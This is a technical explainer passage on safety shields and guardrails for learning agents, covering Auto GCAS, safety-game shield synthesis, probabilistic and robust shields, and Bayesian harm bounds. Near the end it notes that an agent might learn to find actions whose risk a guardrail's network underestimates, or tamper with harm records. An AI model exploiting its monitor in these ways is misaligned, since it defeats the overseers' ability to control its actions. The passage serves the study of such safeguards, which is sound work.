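To limit these nuisance activations, the developers measured how late a pull-up has to be before pilots accept it. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between when a pull-up stops being a nuisance and the last moment the aircraft can still clear the ground.

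Earlier projects had defined the nuisance threshold by height above the ground. The developers of Auto GCAS used time, because the same height leaves a pilot much less time in a steep, fast dive than in a shallow, slow one. They also added two arrows to the pilot's display that move towards each other as an automatic pull-up approaches. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it could avoid false alarms. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers made further small changes after 2010, including to the path predictions and altitude buffers, to reduce nuisance activations and protect against more kinds of crash.

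The evidence that the system works comes from tests and service, not from a proof. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's command for combat aircraft, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures by the autumn of 2010. The system entered service in 2014, and more than 600 F-16s had it by 2016. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* credits it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because the pages date from different times. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that F-16s still carried the system in March 2026.

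Counting an event as a save requires a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. There is little doubt in some cases, such as that of a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began to pull the aircraft out of its dive before the student came round. Calculating a success rate requires both the number of saves and the number of crashes that the system should have prevented but did not. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from crashes of this type. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a rate measured in service.

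The design also assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had the system. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to always save them may fly more aggressively. The arrows on the display could make this worse, because they show a pilot how much closer to the ground the aircraft can go before the system takes over.

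## How does a shield know which actions are safe?

The switching limit in the Simplex version of the tank came from one line of arithmetic. In most systems an engineer cannot find such limits by hand, because an action can be harmless now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before the edge. Shield synthesis computes, for every state, which actions still make it possible to avoid all later violations. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) introduced the idea for systems such as hardware circuits, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted it to controllers that learn by trial and error.

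### From two automata to a game

Synthesis starts from two automata, one for the specification and one that models the environment. The specification is written as a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the trace step by step and moves to an error state at the first violation. Besides the error state, the tank's safety automaton has six states, which record whether the valve is open or shut and whether it must stay that way for zero, one or two more seconds. The automaton moves to the error state if the valve changes too soon or the level leaves the range from 1 to 99 litres.

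The environment model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, divides the level into 100 ranges of one litre each. In one second with the valve open, the level stays in its range or moves up by one or two. With the valve shut, it stays or moves down by one. The real tank has infinitely many levels, but a finite abstraction is enough as long as it includes every change in level that can happen in the real tank.

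A program then combines the two automata into a game. The game has 602 states, made up of 600 combinations of a level range and a valve state, an error state, and a state for behaviour outside the model. In each round the controller picks an action, and the environment picks any response that the abstraction permits. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. Because the game treats water demand as an opponent, a winning strategy works for every pattern of flow that the abstraction permits.

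Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard way to solve such a game. The program starts with all states that are not violations themselves. It removes every state in which each available action has some response that leads out of the set. Each removal may leave other states without a good action, so the program repeats the step until nothing changes. Write F for the set of states without a violation:

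```
W₀   = F
Wₙ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wₙ : for some action a, every response to a leads into Wₙ }
```

Wₙ contains the states from which the controller can avoid a violation for at least n more steps. The sets never grow as n increases, and the game has finitely many states, so eventually Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ. This final set W, called the winning region, contains the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. The shield allows an action exactly when every possible response to it leads to a state in W.

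### The tank's limits

For the tank, the program needs two rounds of removals, and a third round changes nothing.

| Round | Valve | Compulsory seconds left | Levels removed (litres) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shut | 1 or 2 | 1 to 2 | the level may fall below 1 in the next second |
| 1 | open | 1 or 2 | 97 to 99 | the level may pass 99 in the next second |
| 2 | shut | 2 | 2 to 3 | the next state may be one that round 1 removed |
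| 2 | open | 2 | 95 to 97 | the next state may be one that round 1 removed |

These rows cover only nine of the game states where the level is still within bounds. In the others, the controller has a safe option, since an open valve never lowers the level and a shut valve never raises it.

The limits follow from the table. The table rules out a level above 95 litres with two compulsory seconds left, and opening the valve above 93 litres could lead there within a second. Three seconds at 2 litres a second would add 6 litres and take the level above 99. Closing the valve below 4 litres could leave less than 1 litre after three seconds at 1 litre a second. The shield therefore bars both actions. It also forces the valve open if the level is below 2 litres and the valve is shut but free to move. The valve must then stay open until the level reaches 4 litres.

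The earlier hand calculation gave 94 litres as the limit for opening. The shield is stricter because its model uses whole litres and treats any level above 99 as a violation.

### Lists and corrections

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to a controller. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the controller a list of allowed actions before each decision. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the controller's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the tank is at 95 litres and the valve is shut, a pre-shield lists only "close", and a post-shield changes "open" to "close". Both use the same winning region and give the same guarantee.

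A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any controller, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield.

When a post-shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the designer must decide what reward the learner gets. If the learner is penalized for the unsafe action, it tends to avoid that action later, though nothing guarantees this. If it receives the reward for the substitute action, it may keep proposing the unsafe one forever. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training. The learner can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the post-shield then carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

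### Correctness and minimal interference

In their correctness theorem, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the real environment does only what the abstraction permits, every trace of the shielded system satisfies the specification and the shield always has at least one action to offer. In the proof, the game starts in the winning region. From every state there, at least one action keeps the game in the region however the environment responds, and the shield allows only such actions, so the game never leaves. The argument does not depend on how the controller chooses, so it also holds during training. If the starting state lies outside the winning region, no shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues say that the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirements.

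By the theorem on minimal interference, the shield blocks only what it has to. If it blocks an action after some trace, the environment could force a violation if the action went ahead, and would do so within finitely many steps because the specification is a safety property. The proof uses an imaginary environment that picks at random among all the responses that the abstraction permits. This environment could have produced the trace so far, and in it the steps that lead to the violation have a probability above zero, whatever the controller does later. A shield that allowed the action would thus be unsafe in at least one environment that fits both the model and the observations.

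A shield's interference is minimal only relative to its abstraction. If the people in the building always draw at least half a litre a second, the valve can safely open at 94 litres, because the level then rises to 98.5 at most. The shield still blocks this, because its model includes seconds with no demand. It also blocks actions that would have turned out well by luck. The tank's shield keeps the valve shut at 95 litres even on a day when heavy demand would have prevented an overflow, whereas Ray's gates never alter an acceptable trace.

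### When the environment leaves the model

The game also needs a rule for behaviour that the abstraction excludes, such as a fall of 4 litres in one second. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any such behaviour moves the game to a "paradise state", from which the controller always wins. Without this rule, the environment could win by doing things that the real tank cannot do, and no shield would exist. But the rule also means that the correctness theorem guarantees the specification only until the tank does something that the abstraction excludes.

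Every action is winning in the paradise state, so after a pipe bursts, or after a single faulty reading that jumps by 5 litres, a shield built exactly this way allows everything from then on. Könighofer and colleagues advise engineers to define a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region, and the paradise state needs one too.

A sudden jump shows that the model is wrong, so a monitor could raise an alarm. But a monitor can't detect the stuck level sensor from the earlier examples this way, because the abstraction allows a constant level whether the valve is open or shut.

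### Learning with a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compared learners with and without shields in several simulations. The maze comes from Alshiekh and colleagues' conference version of the paper.

| Simulation | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid with walls and bombs | 2 seconds | only unshielded learners incurred penalties for violations |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | only a shielded learner that ranked three actions, with no penalty for blocked ones, found the best path |
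| Car driving around a block | 2 seconds | the shielded car never crashed, and the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training |
| Water tank | under 1 second | both learners reached an optimal policy, the shielded one much sooner |
| Maze like the game Pac-Man | under 7 seconds | the shielded player cleared the maze from the first episode |

On the grids, the model matched the simulated world exactly, so the theorem predicts the absence of violations there. That result is not evidence about worlds that are hard to model. The experiments are more informative about learning speed. Shielded learners usually learned faster, probably because they lost no episodes to crashes. But in Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations without changing the learner's performance. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield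 can even slow learning, because an agent may learn something useful from states the shield blocks.

### Tools that write the model

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) explain in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that few reinforcement learning researchers have used shields because they had to write the environment model in a specialist language and connect the synthesis program, Tempest, to their own learning software by hand. The new library TempestPy makes the connection in a few lines of code. It comes with MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving adversaries. MiniGridSafe generates the model automatically from each world's definition.

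In one of these worlds, an adversary patrols the area the agent has to cross. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, while the adversary kept catching the unshielded agent throughout training. The model of such a world is accurate because the same definition produces both the model and the world. A real tank or road has no definition to translate into a model, and Pranger and Könighofer say that shielding still requires a specified model.

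*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) generates shields from written manuals for AI agents in which a language model decides which software tools to call. One manual, for booking business trips, requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 kilometres. Several language-model agents translate the manual into temporal logic and test the translation on sample traces. A program turns the formulas into a game in which the shielded agent picks a tool call and the environment determines the result. Solving the game shows which calls are unsafe at each point. An agent told only that its call was wrong may keep repeating it, so the shield also suggests a call that makes progress, such as the distance check.

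Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts. On airline tasks, the shield raised this rate from 34 to 61 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. On banking tasks, it raised the rate from 0 to 76 per cent for the much weaker Llama 3.1. For Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks, the rate rose only from 23 to 26 per cent, an increase smaller than the standard error.

The results are well short of 100 per cent, and the theorems do not guarantee better ones because they apply only to the formulas. Anand and colleagues point out that their tests do not prove that the formulas capture every rule in the manual. Another language model converts the task description and any free text from the tools into events for the game, and it can misread them. An agent can also obey every rule and still fail to finish its task.

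### Learning the model from data

In the lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) described an accurate world model as the central assumption of shielding. If nobody can write such a model, a program may be able to learn one from traces.

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build the shield while the controller trains. Their program arranges the traces so far in a tree and merges branches that behave alike, which produces a small automaton. It then solves the safety game for that automaton, and repeats the process regularly as new traces come in. Merging lets the shield block an action that the controller has never tried in a given state, if that action led to a safety violation in a state that looks similar.

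The program must also handle actions with unknown effects. Blocking them all would prevent the controller from learning, so Waga and colleagues treat them as safe. As a result, the shield cannot prevent the first accident of each kind. Their correctness theorem applies only once the learned automaton includes everything the real system can do. The shield makes this harder to achieve, because the controller gathers no data on blocked actions. Waga and colleagues argue that the data will eventually suffice to block all unsafe actions if the controller tries every allowed action and the episodes are long enough.

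The method reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven simulations used to test it. One was a version of the water tank, where training without a shield had produced about 1,884 such episodes. The reduction was 77 per cent in a car-racing simulation, but only about 20 per cent, from 6,996 to 5,623 episodes, on a small grid with a second robot. On that grid, the controller trained with the shield was safe in 73 per cent of test episodes, compared with 80 per cent for the one trained without it. Repeatedly rebuilding the shield also made training slower. For the tank, it took about 101 minutes instead of 31.

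In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) describe a program that learns a Markov decision process, an environment model in which each action leads to next states with given probabilities. The program treats unknown actions as harmless during training but as violations in the final shield, so the finished agent can no longer try them. This is more cautious, but the shield's information about familiar actions still comes from a limited sample.

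Tappler and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents in 24 grid worlds with pits and slippery tiles. In some medium-sized worlds where the direct route ran past the pits, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents after about twice as many. In worlds where the pits were further from the best route, the shield made hardly any difference. The first shield allows every action, and in the harder worlds both kinds of agent kept falling into pits early in training.

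More recent work tries to account for the uncertainty in a learned model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes a shield for a set of possible transition probabilities and proves that it is safe for every member of the set. When the set comes from samples, it contains the true probabilities only with a chosen confidence, so the safety guarantee holds only with that confidence. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the shield may start out cautious and adapts as the estimates improve. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead repairs the shield's assumptions about the environment when the environment violates them during operation.

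### How far synthesis scales

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of its graph. The tank's game has only 602 states and is quick to solve, but the number of states multiplies with every added component. Two tanks that share a limited water supply need a joint game with about 600 × 600 = 360,000 states. Three tanks need 216 million, and four need about 130 billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. TempestPy can handle only small models because it stores every state individually.

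A complicated specification can also make the game too large. For one kind of shield, *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) gives a bound on the game's size that grows exponentially with the number of states in the specification's automaton. If the automaton has 20 states, the game could have up to 84 million states.

Engineers can reduce the size of the game by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety. The tank's game ignores the heater, for example. In the driving simulation, the learner used the car's exact position and heading, but the shield only needed to know which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the model into connected parts so that a computer can work on them in parallel. *GenSys* (2021) describes a program that represents sets of states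 by formulas instead of lists, so it can solve games with infinitely many states. The winning region is exact if the calculation finishes, but the calculation may run forever.

A coarser model makes the game smaller too, but the shield then blocks more acceptable actions. With ranges of 10 litres instead of 1, the tank's game would have about 60 states. The model would no longer record the level within each 10-litre range, so it would have to assume that the level could move into the next range every second. Three seconds with the valve open could then take the level from the 60s into the 90s, where it might be above 99. The shield would have to block opening the valve at 60 litres or more and, for the same reason, closing it below 40.

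## Can a shield keep the probability of harm below a limit?

The shields described so far block any action after which the environment could force a violation, however unlikely. If every action carries some risk, such a shield may block nearly everything or not exist at all. Suppose the mains that feed the tank surge about once every million seconds, and each surge pushes in 20 litres even when the valve is shut. In a safety game, the environment can cause a surge after every action. Five surges in a row would flood the tank from any level, so the winning region is empty. But a tank at 20 litres is much safer than one at 90, which a single surge would flood.

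### Comparing each action with the safest one

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) relaxed the requirement to allow violations, but only with a small probability. One of their examples is a self-driving taxi whose specification limits the probability of a collision to 0.5 per cent.

A shield of this kind needs a Markov decision process as its environment model. Write P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The minimal probability of harm, V(s), is the probability of reaching a bad state from s if every choice from then on is as safe as possible. It is the smallest solution of these equations:

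```
V(s)    = 1                        if s is a bad state
V(s)    = min over a of Q(s, a)    otherwise
Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)    summed over all next states s′
```

Q(s, a) is the risk of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues allows action a in state s exactly when

δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, it allows any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes the test, so the agent is never left without a move.

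Over unlimited time, V(s) is often 1. For example, enough surges will eventually come close together to flood any tank. Jansen and colleagues therefore calculated the risk over only the next ten steps. They tested the shield on a version of Pac-Man, with a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from smaller mazes. Over 300 training episodes with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four the player never won, because ten steps of warning were too few for the player to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift completed 71 per cent of its episodes when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit, and 16 per cent without a shield.

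The largest maze took about six hours of computing beforehand. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by calculating risks during operation. For example, while a robot is driving down a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each turn the robot could take at the end.

A shield can miss a risk completely if its horizon is too short. Brorholt and colleagues simulated a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Shields that checked 75 steps ahead or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes under the final policies were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With a shield that checked 100 steps ahead, no episodes were unsafe.

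### Small risks that add up

Even with an unlimited horizon, a δ-shield does not keep the total risk below a limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-step example. In each of the first two steps, the agent chooses between a careful action, which is harmless, and a risky one, which causes harm with probability 0.1. The third step causes harm with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The risk limit for the whole run is 0.2.

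If the agent is careful twice, the probability of harm is 0.1. One risky action raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is within the limit, but two raise it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which exceeds it.

A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 compares 0.19 with 0.1 at the first step and allows the risky action. The comparison is the same at the second step, so the shield allows the risky action again. Tuning δ does not help, because any value up to about 0.53 allows both risky actions and any higher value blocks both, although one would be acceptable. A fixed threshold of 0.2 also allows both, because at each step the risk from there on is 0.19 if the agent takes the risky action and is careful afterwards. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability under their shield.

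The shield needs a memory, because it should allow the risky action at the second step only if the agent was careful at the first. But remembering the past is not enough in general.

### Why no shield can both keep the limit and leave safe agents alone

For a specification that forbids every violation, the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee safety and never interfere with an agent that is certain to be safe in the model. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can offer both guarantees for a risk limit between 0 and 1. Their proof uses an environment with two branches. A fair coin sends the agent left or right. On either branch, it can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm. The risk limit is 0.5. Consider three agents:

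| Agent | Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | harmless | 0.5 |
| B | harmless | harmful | 0.5 |
| C | harmful | harmful | 1 |

Agents A and B are within the limit, so a shield that leaves every safe agent alone must allow the harmful action on the left for A and on the right for B. Under the same shield, agent C causes harm with certainty. If the coin sends C left, its history and action are the same as A's, so the shield allows the harmful action. If the coin sends C right, they are the same as B's, so the shield allows it there too. The shield therefore can't stop C without interfering with A or B.

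The same example works for any limit of at least 0.5 but below 1. It also works for a limit below 0.5 if the harmful action causes harm with a probability of twice the limit. One such action then uses up the whole limit, and two exceed it.

The theorem holds however much computing power the shield has and however accurate its model is. A shield receives only one path, but the limit applies to the whole tree of paths the agent might have taken. As with Schneider's ban on leaking secrets, no single run can satisfy or violate the limit on its own.

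### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Something has to give, and Heck and colleagues describe shields that give up different things. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all the paths it did not take. It keeps a running total of the extra risk along the actual path, with each step weighted by the probability of getting that far:

extra risk = Σ Pr(path up to step k) · (Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)).

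The shield allows an action as long as this total stays within the limit minus the unavoidable risk at the start. In the three-step example, this allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A first risky action uses 0.09 of it. A second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it. In the two-branch example, the allowance is 0.5 and the harmful action uses 0.5 in either branch, so the shield allows agent C to cause harm every time. An optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it does not guarantee that the probability of harm stays within the limit.

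A pessimistic shield allows a risky action only after the agent has been careful enough to keep the probability of harm within the limit, even if it acted as dangerously as possible on every other path. In the three-step example, it blocks the risky action at the first step but allows it at the second. In the two-branch example, it blocks all harm, although the limit would permit some. This shield guarantees that the limit holds, but it is often much too strict.

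A saturated shield also guarantees the limit, and allowing any more agents would break that guarantee. In the two-branch example, one saturated shield allows harm only on the left and another only on the right. There is no safety reason to prefer either, so the choice can depend on what the agent needs.

Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step from logs of an agent's behaviour. The program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then takes each logged choice in turn, together with the history that led to it. It adds the choice to the shield if even the most dangerous agent that the new shield would allow stays within the limit, and discards it otherwise. The order matters because allowing a useless risk early can leave too little of the limit for a useful one. The shield approaches a saturated one as the log grows.

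The program can also do this during operation, provided it updates the shield only between episodes. If it updated the shield during an episode, it could allow the harmful action on whichever branch the coin toss had led to, and agent C would get past the shield again.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks with known models, using greedy, timid and random agents. The table shows the greedy agent's results on three of the tasks. Each cell gives the probability of harm, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

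| Shield | Drone delivery, limit 20% | Power management, limit 5% | Larger drone delivery, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0%, all | 47.9%, all | 91.2%, all |
| Safest actions only | 0%, 20.7% | 0%, 77.1% | 0%, 16.0% |
| δ-shield that limits the difference in risk | 24.0%, about all | 47.9%, about all | 13.9%, 91.5% |
| Built during operation | 16.0%, 53.8% | 4.7%, 83.9% | 19.7%, 73.3% |
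| Built from logs | 20.0%, 65.6% | 5.0%, 84.8% | 20.0%, 74.3% |
| Built from logs, without memory | 5.4%, 23.9% | 4.4%, 84.4% | 0%, 16.0% |

The δ-shield in the table limits the difference in risk rather than the ratio, because the safest action in these tasks has no risk at all and the original test would block every other action. It had almost no effect on the agent in the first two tasks. In the third, it happened to stay within the limit and was more permissive than any of the guaranteed shields. The pessimistic shield was too strict to be useful, and the optimistic one did no better than the δ-shield. In most cases, shields built from logs needed about 40,000 construction steps to come close to their best result, and they used less than 500 megabytes of memory.

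### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had already described a shield that avoids the conflict by requiring more information from the agent. The agent starts with a budget equal to the risk limit. Along with each action, it must state how large its budget will be in each state that could come next. If the current budget is y and the proposed budgets are v(s′), the shield allows the action only if

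Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) ≤ y, and v(s′) ≥ V(s′) for every s′.

The average of the new budgets may not exceed the current one, and each must be at least the unavoidable risk in its state. A bad state has an unavoidable risk of 1, so entering it requires a budget of 1. Since the average budget never grows, the probability of reaching a bad state cannot exceed the starting budget.

In the two-branch example, the agent must divide its budget before the coin lands. Agent A assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right, and agent B does the opposite, so both average 0.5. Agent C would need 1 on both sides, which averages 1, so the shield rejects this split. The shield can now distinguish C from A and B because it receives part of the agent's plan for the path not taken. The guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, because the shield enforces the budget the agent stated.

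If V is exact, the agent can still use the best policy (rule for choosing actions) within the limit. In practice a program calculates V by repeated approximation, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use methods that overestimate V rather than underestimate it, because too low a value would break the guarantee. Their shielded agents kept to limits between 0.1 and 5 per cent throughout training, including in a Pac-Man maze with more than 100,000 states. However, the method makes the learning problem larger, and on two grids where the direct route led through lava, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than the unshielded one. Unlike an ordinary post-shield, the method also cannot simply be added to a finished controller that does not take budgets into account.

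### When the probabilities are estimates

These guarantees hold for the probabilities in the model, which engineers usually have to estimate from data. A shield that treats the estimates as exact can be badly wrong. If an action caused no harm in 50 trials, its estimated risk is zero, but an action with a true risk of 2 per cent would also cause no harm in 50 trials more than a third of the time.

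In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proposed a robust shield that replaces each estimated probability with an interval calculated from the number of samples. The shield applies the budget rule to the worst probabilities within the intervals. Suppose an action's probability of harm is between 10 and 30 per cent, and the current budget is 20 per cent. The robust shield blocks the action because 30 per cent exceeds the budget. A shield that used the most optimistic value, 10 per cent, would allow it.

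With a limit of 1 per cent and a confidence level of 95 per cent, the method guarantees that in at least 95 per cent of the datasets that the sampling could have produced, every agent that follows the resulting shield causes harm with a probability of at most 1 per cent. The 95 per cent applies to the whole model, so each interval has to meet a higher confidence level. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, it is enough for each interval to miss the true value with a probability of at most 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005.

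The 5 per cent chance that the intervals miss must be added to the 1 per cent risk limit. When both the sample and the run are treated as random, the guarantee therefore limits the probability of harm only to 6 per cent, because it does not cover cases where the intervals miss. Harm may well be rare in those cases too, but the theorem does not prove it. Lowering the risk limit to 0.1 per cent would reduce the total only to 5.1 per cent, so a strict limit is of little use without a correspondingly high confidence level. An unlucky sample also affects every run of the same shield, not just one.

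More samples narrow the intervals, but no number of samples can prove that an event is impossible. A surge that comes once in a million seconds would probably not appear in 20,000 samples, the largest number per state and action in the experiments. The robust shield therefore also relies on the assumption that the engineers know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition.

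Those experiments used a simulator to sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The robust shields met the required safety level in every environment where there was enough data to build them. Shields based on exact estimates often failed to meet it with small or moderate samples, though they frequently earned higher rewards. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test episodes, repeated with three random seeds. These tests can detect a shield that fails often but are too few to confirm a limit of 1 per cent, so the main support for the robust shield is the proof.

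Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work without a simulator. They compute a robust shield from a fixed set of past runs and use it to improve an existing policy without new trials. In most tests, the shield prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case performance, especially when data was scarce. But to keep the computation manageable, the shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so the risks can add up as in the three-step example.

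Brorholt and colleagues collect the data while the shielded agent learns. Their shield also ignores past risk. It allows an action if the risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5 per cent. If no action meets this limit, it allows those whose risk is closest to that of the safest action. In an aircraft simulation, the robust version produced policies with an 8.3 per cent probability of an unsafe episode, partly because the shield was cautious. The agent found a mediocre route early and gathered data on it, which narrowed the intervals there. The intervals for other routes stayed wide, which made those routes look more dangerous, so the shield kept the agent on the mediocre one. To counter this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield in a random 5 per cent of training steps, which gives up some safety to gather more information.

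*ProSh* (2025) uses a neural network, rather than a model of the environment, to estimate the remaining risk. Its guarantee is only as good as the network's estimates, and its theory covers only environments without randomness.

### Bounding harm with a set of theories

A robust shield works with a fixed list of states and an interval for each transition probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats a more general kind of uncertainty, using a set of theories about the world that each assign probabilities to observations and to harm. Each theory has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as data comes in. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data under that theory.

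Averaging the predicted harm over all theories can be dangerous, because the true theory may be in the minority. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The only way to be sure of not underestimating the risk is to go by the member who predicts the most harm. But a shield that took every conceivable theory into account would forbid everything, so it should consider only plausible ones.

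They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let p* be the prior of the true theory and ε the acceptable probability of error. If α < ε · p*, then with probability at least 1 − ε, the following holds at all times and for every proposed action:

true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts.

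The proof starts from the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior does not increase on average as data arrives, so the posterior has a probability of at most ε of ever falling below ε · p*. While the posterior stays above that value, it is greater than α. Since the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory is then among those kept, and its prediction is no higher than the highest prediction among the kept theories. The argument does not require independent observations, so it still applies when the agent's own actions influence the data. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound that holds after enough observations, but the theorem does not specify how many are needed.

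The bound doesn't require a known model, but it assumes that the true theory is in the set and has a prior above zero. It also gets weaker as that prior shrinks. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a gambling machine with ten arms, whose pay-outs depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits. The 1,024 possible strings are equally probable at first, so limiting the probability of error to 5 per cent requires an α below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. In a set of theories rich enough to describe a household or a company, the true theory would have a far smaller prior.

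In the experiment, the machine exploded if a pay-out was too high, which ended the episode. A guardrail rejected every action whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold. With a small α, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. So the guardrail did not work well at the settings for which the theorem gives a useful guarantee.

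Even a guardrail that used the true theory did badly at a threshold of 0.1 because, as with a δ-shield, the threshold applies to each action separately. An episode had up to 25 actions. If all 25 carry a risk of 0.1, the probability of an explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. A threshold of 0.1 / 25 = 0.004 per action would keep the risk of the whole episode below 0.1.

Bengio and colleagues list several problems with turning the theorem into a working guardrail. Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over realistic theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them, and the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. Someone must also define harm. If the data contains only recorded harm, a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts records of harm fit it equally well until the recording fails. The cautious rule offers some protection because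 it can keep both theories. If tampering with the records is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes a guardrail of this general kind in its proposal for "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses two of the remaining gaps, errors in the learned predictor and risk that builds up over a whole run. Its guardrail withholds an answer if answering would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set amount compared with staying silent. The theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor whose use, even with the guardrail, raises the log-odds over the whole run by more than a second threshold, which people have to choose. This threshold limits the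 increase in risk, not its level. An increase of 0.1 in the log-odds takes a risk of 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and a risk of 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent.

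## How many runs buy how much confidence?

Probabilistic shields calculate risk from a model that a program can analyse state by state. Many systems are too large for that, but a computer can still simulate them. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes a method in which a simulator generates random runs and a monitor checks each one against a formal specification. A statistical method then uses the verdicts to estimate the probability that the system meets the specification, or to decide whether that probability is above or below a threshold. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (Jegourel, Legay and colleagues, 2015) notes that these monitors have much in common with those of runtime verification. The main difference is that specifications in statistical model checking usually have explicit time limits, so every run gets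 a verdict.

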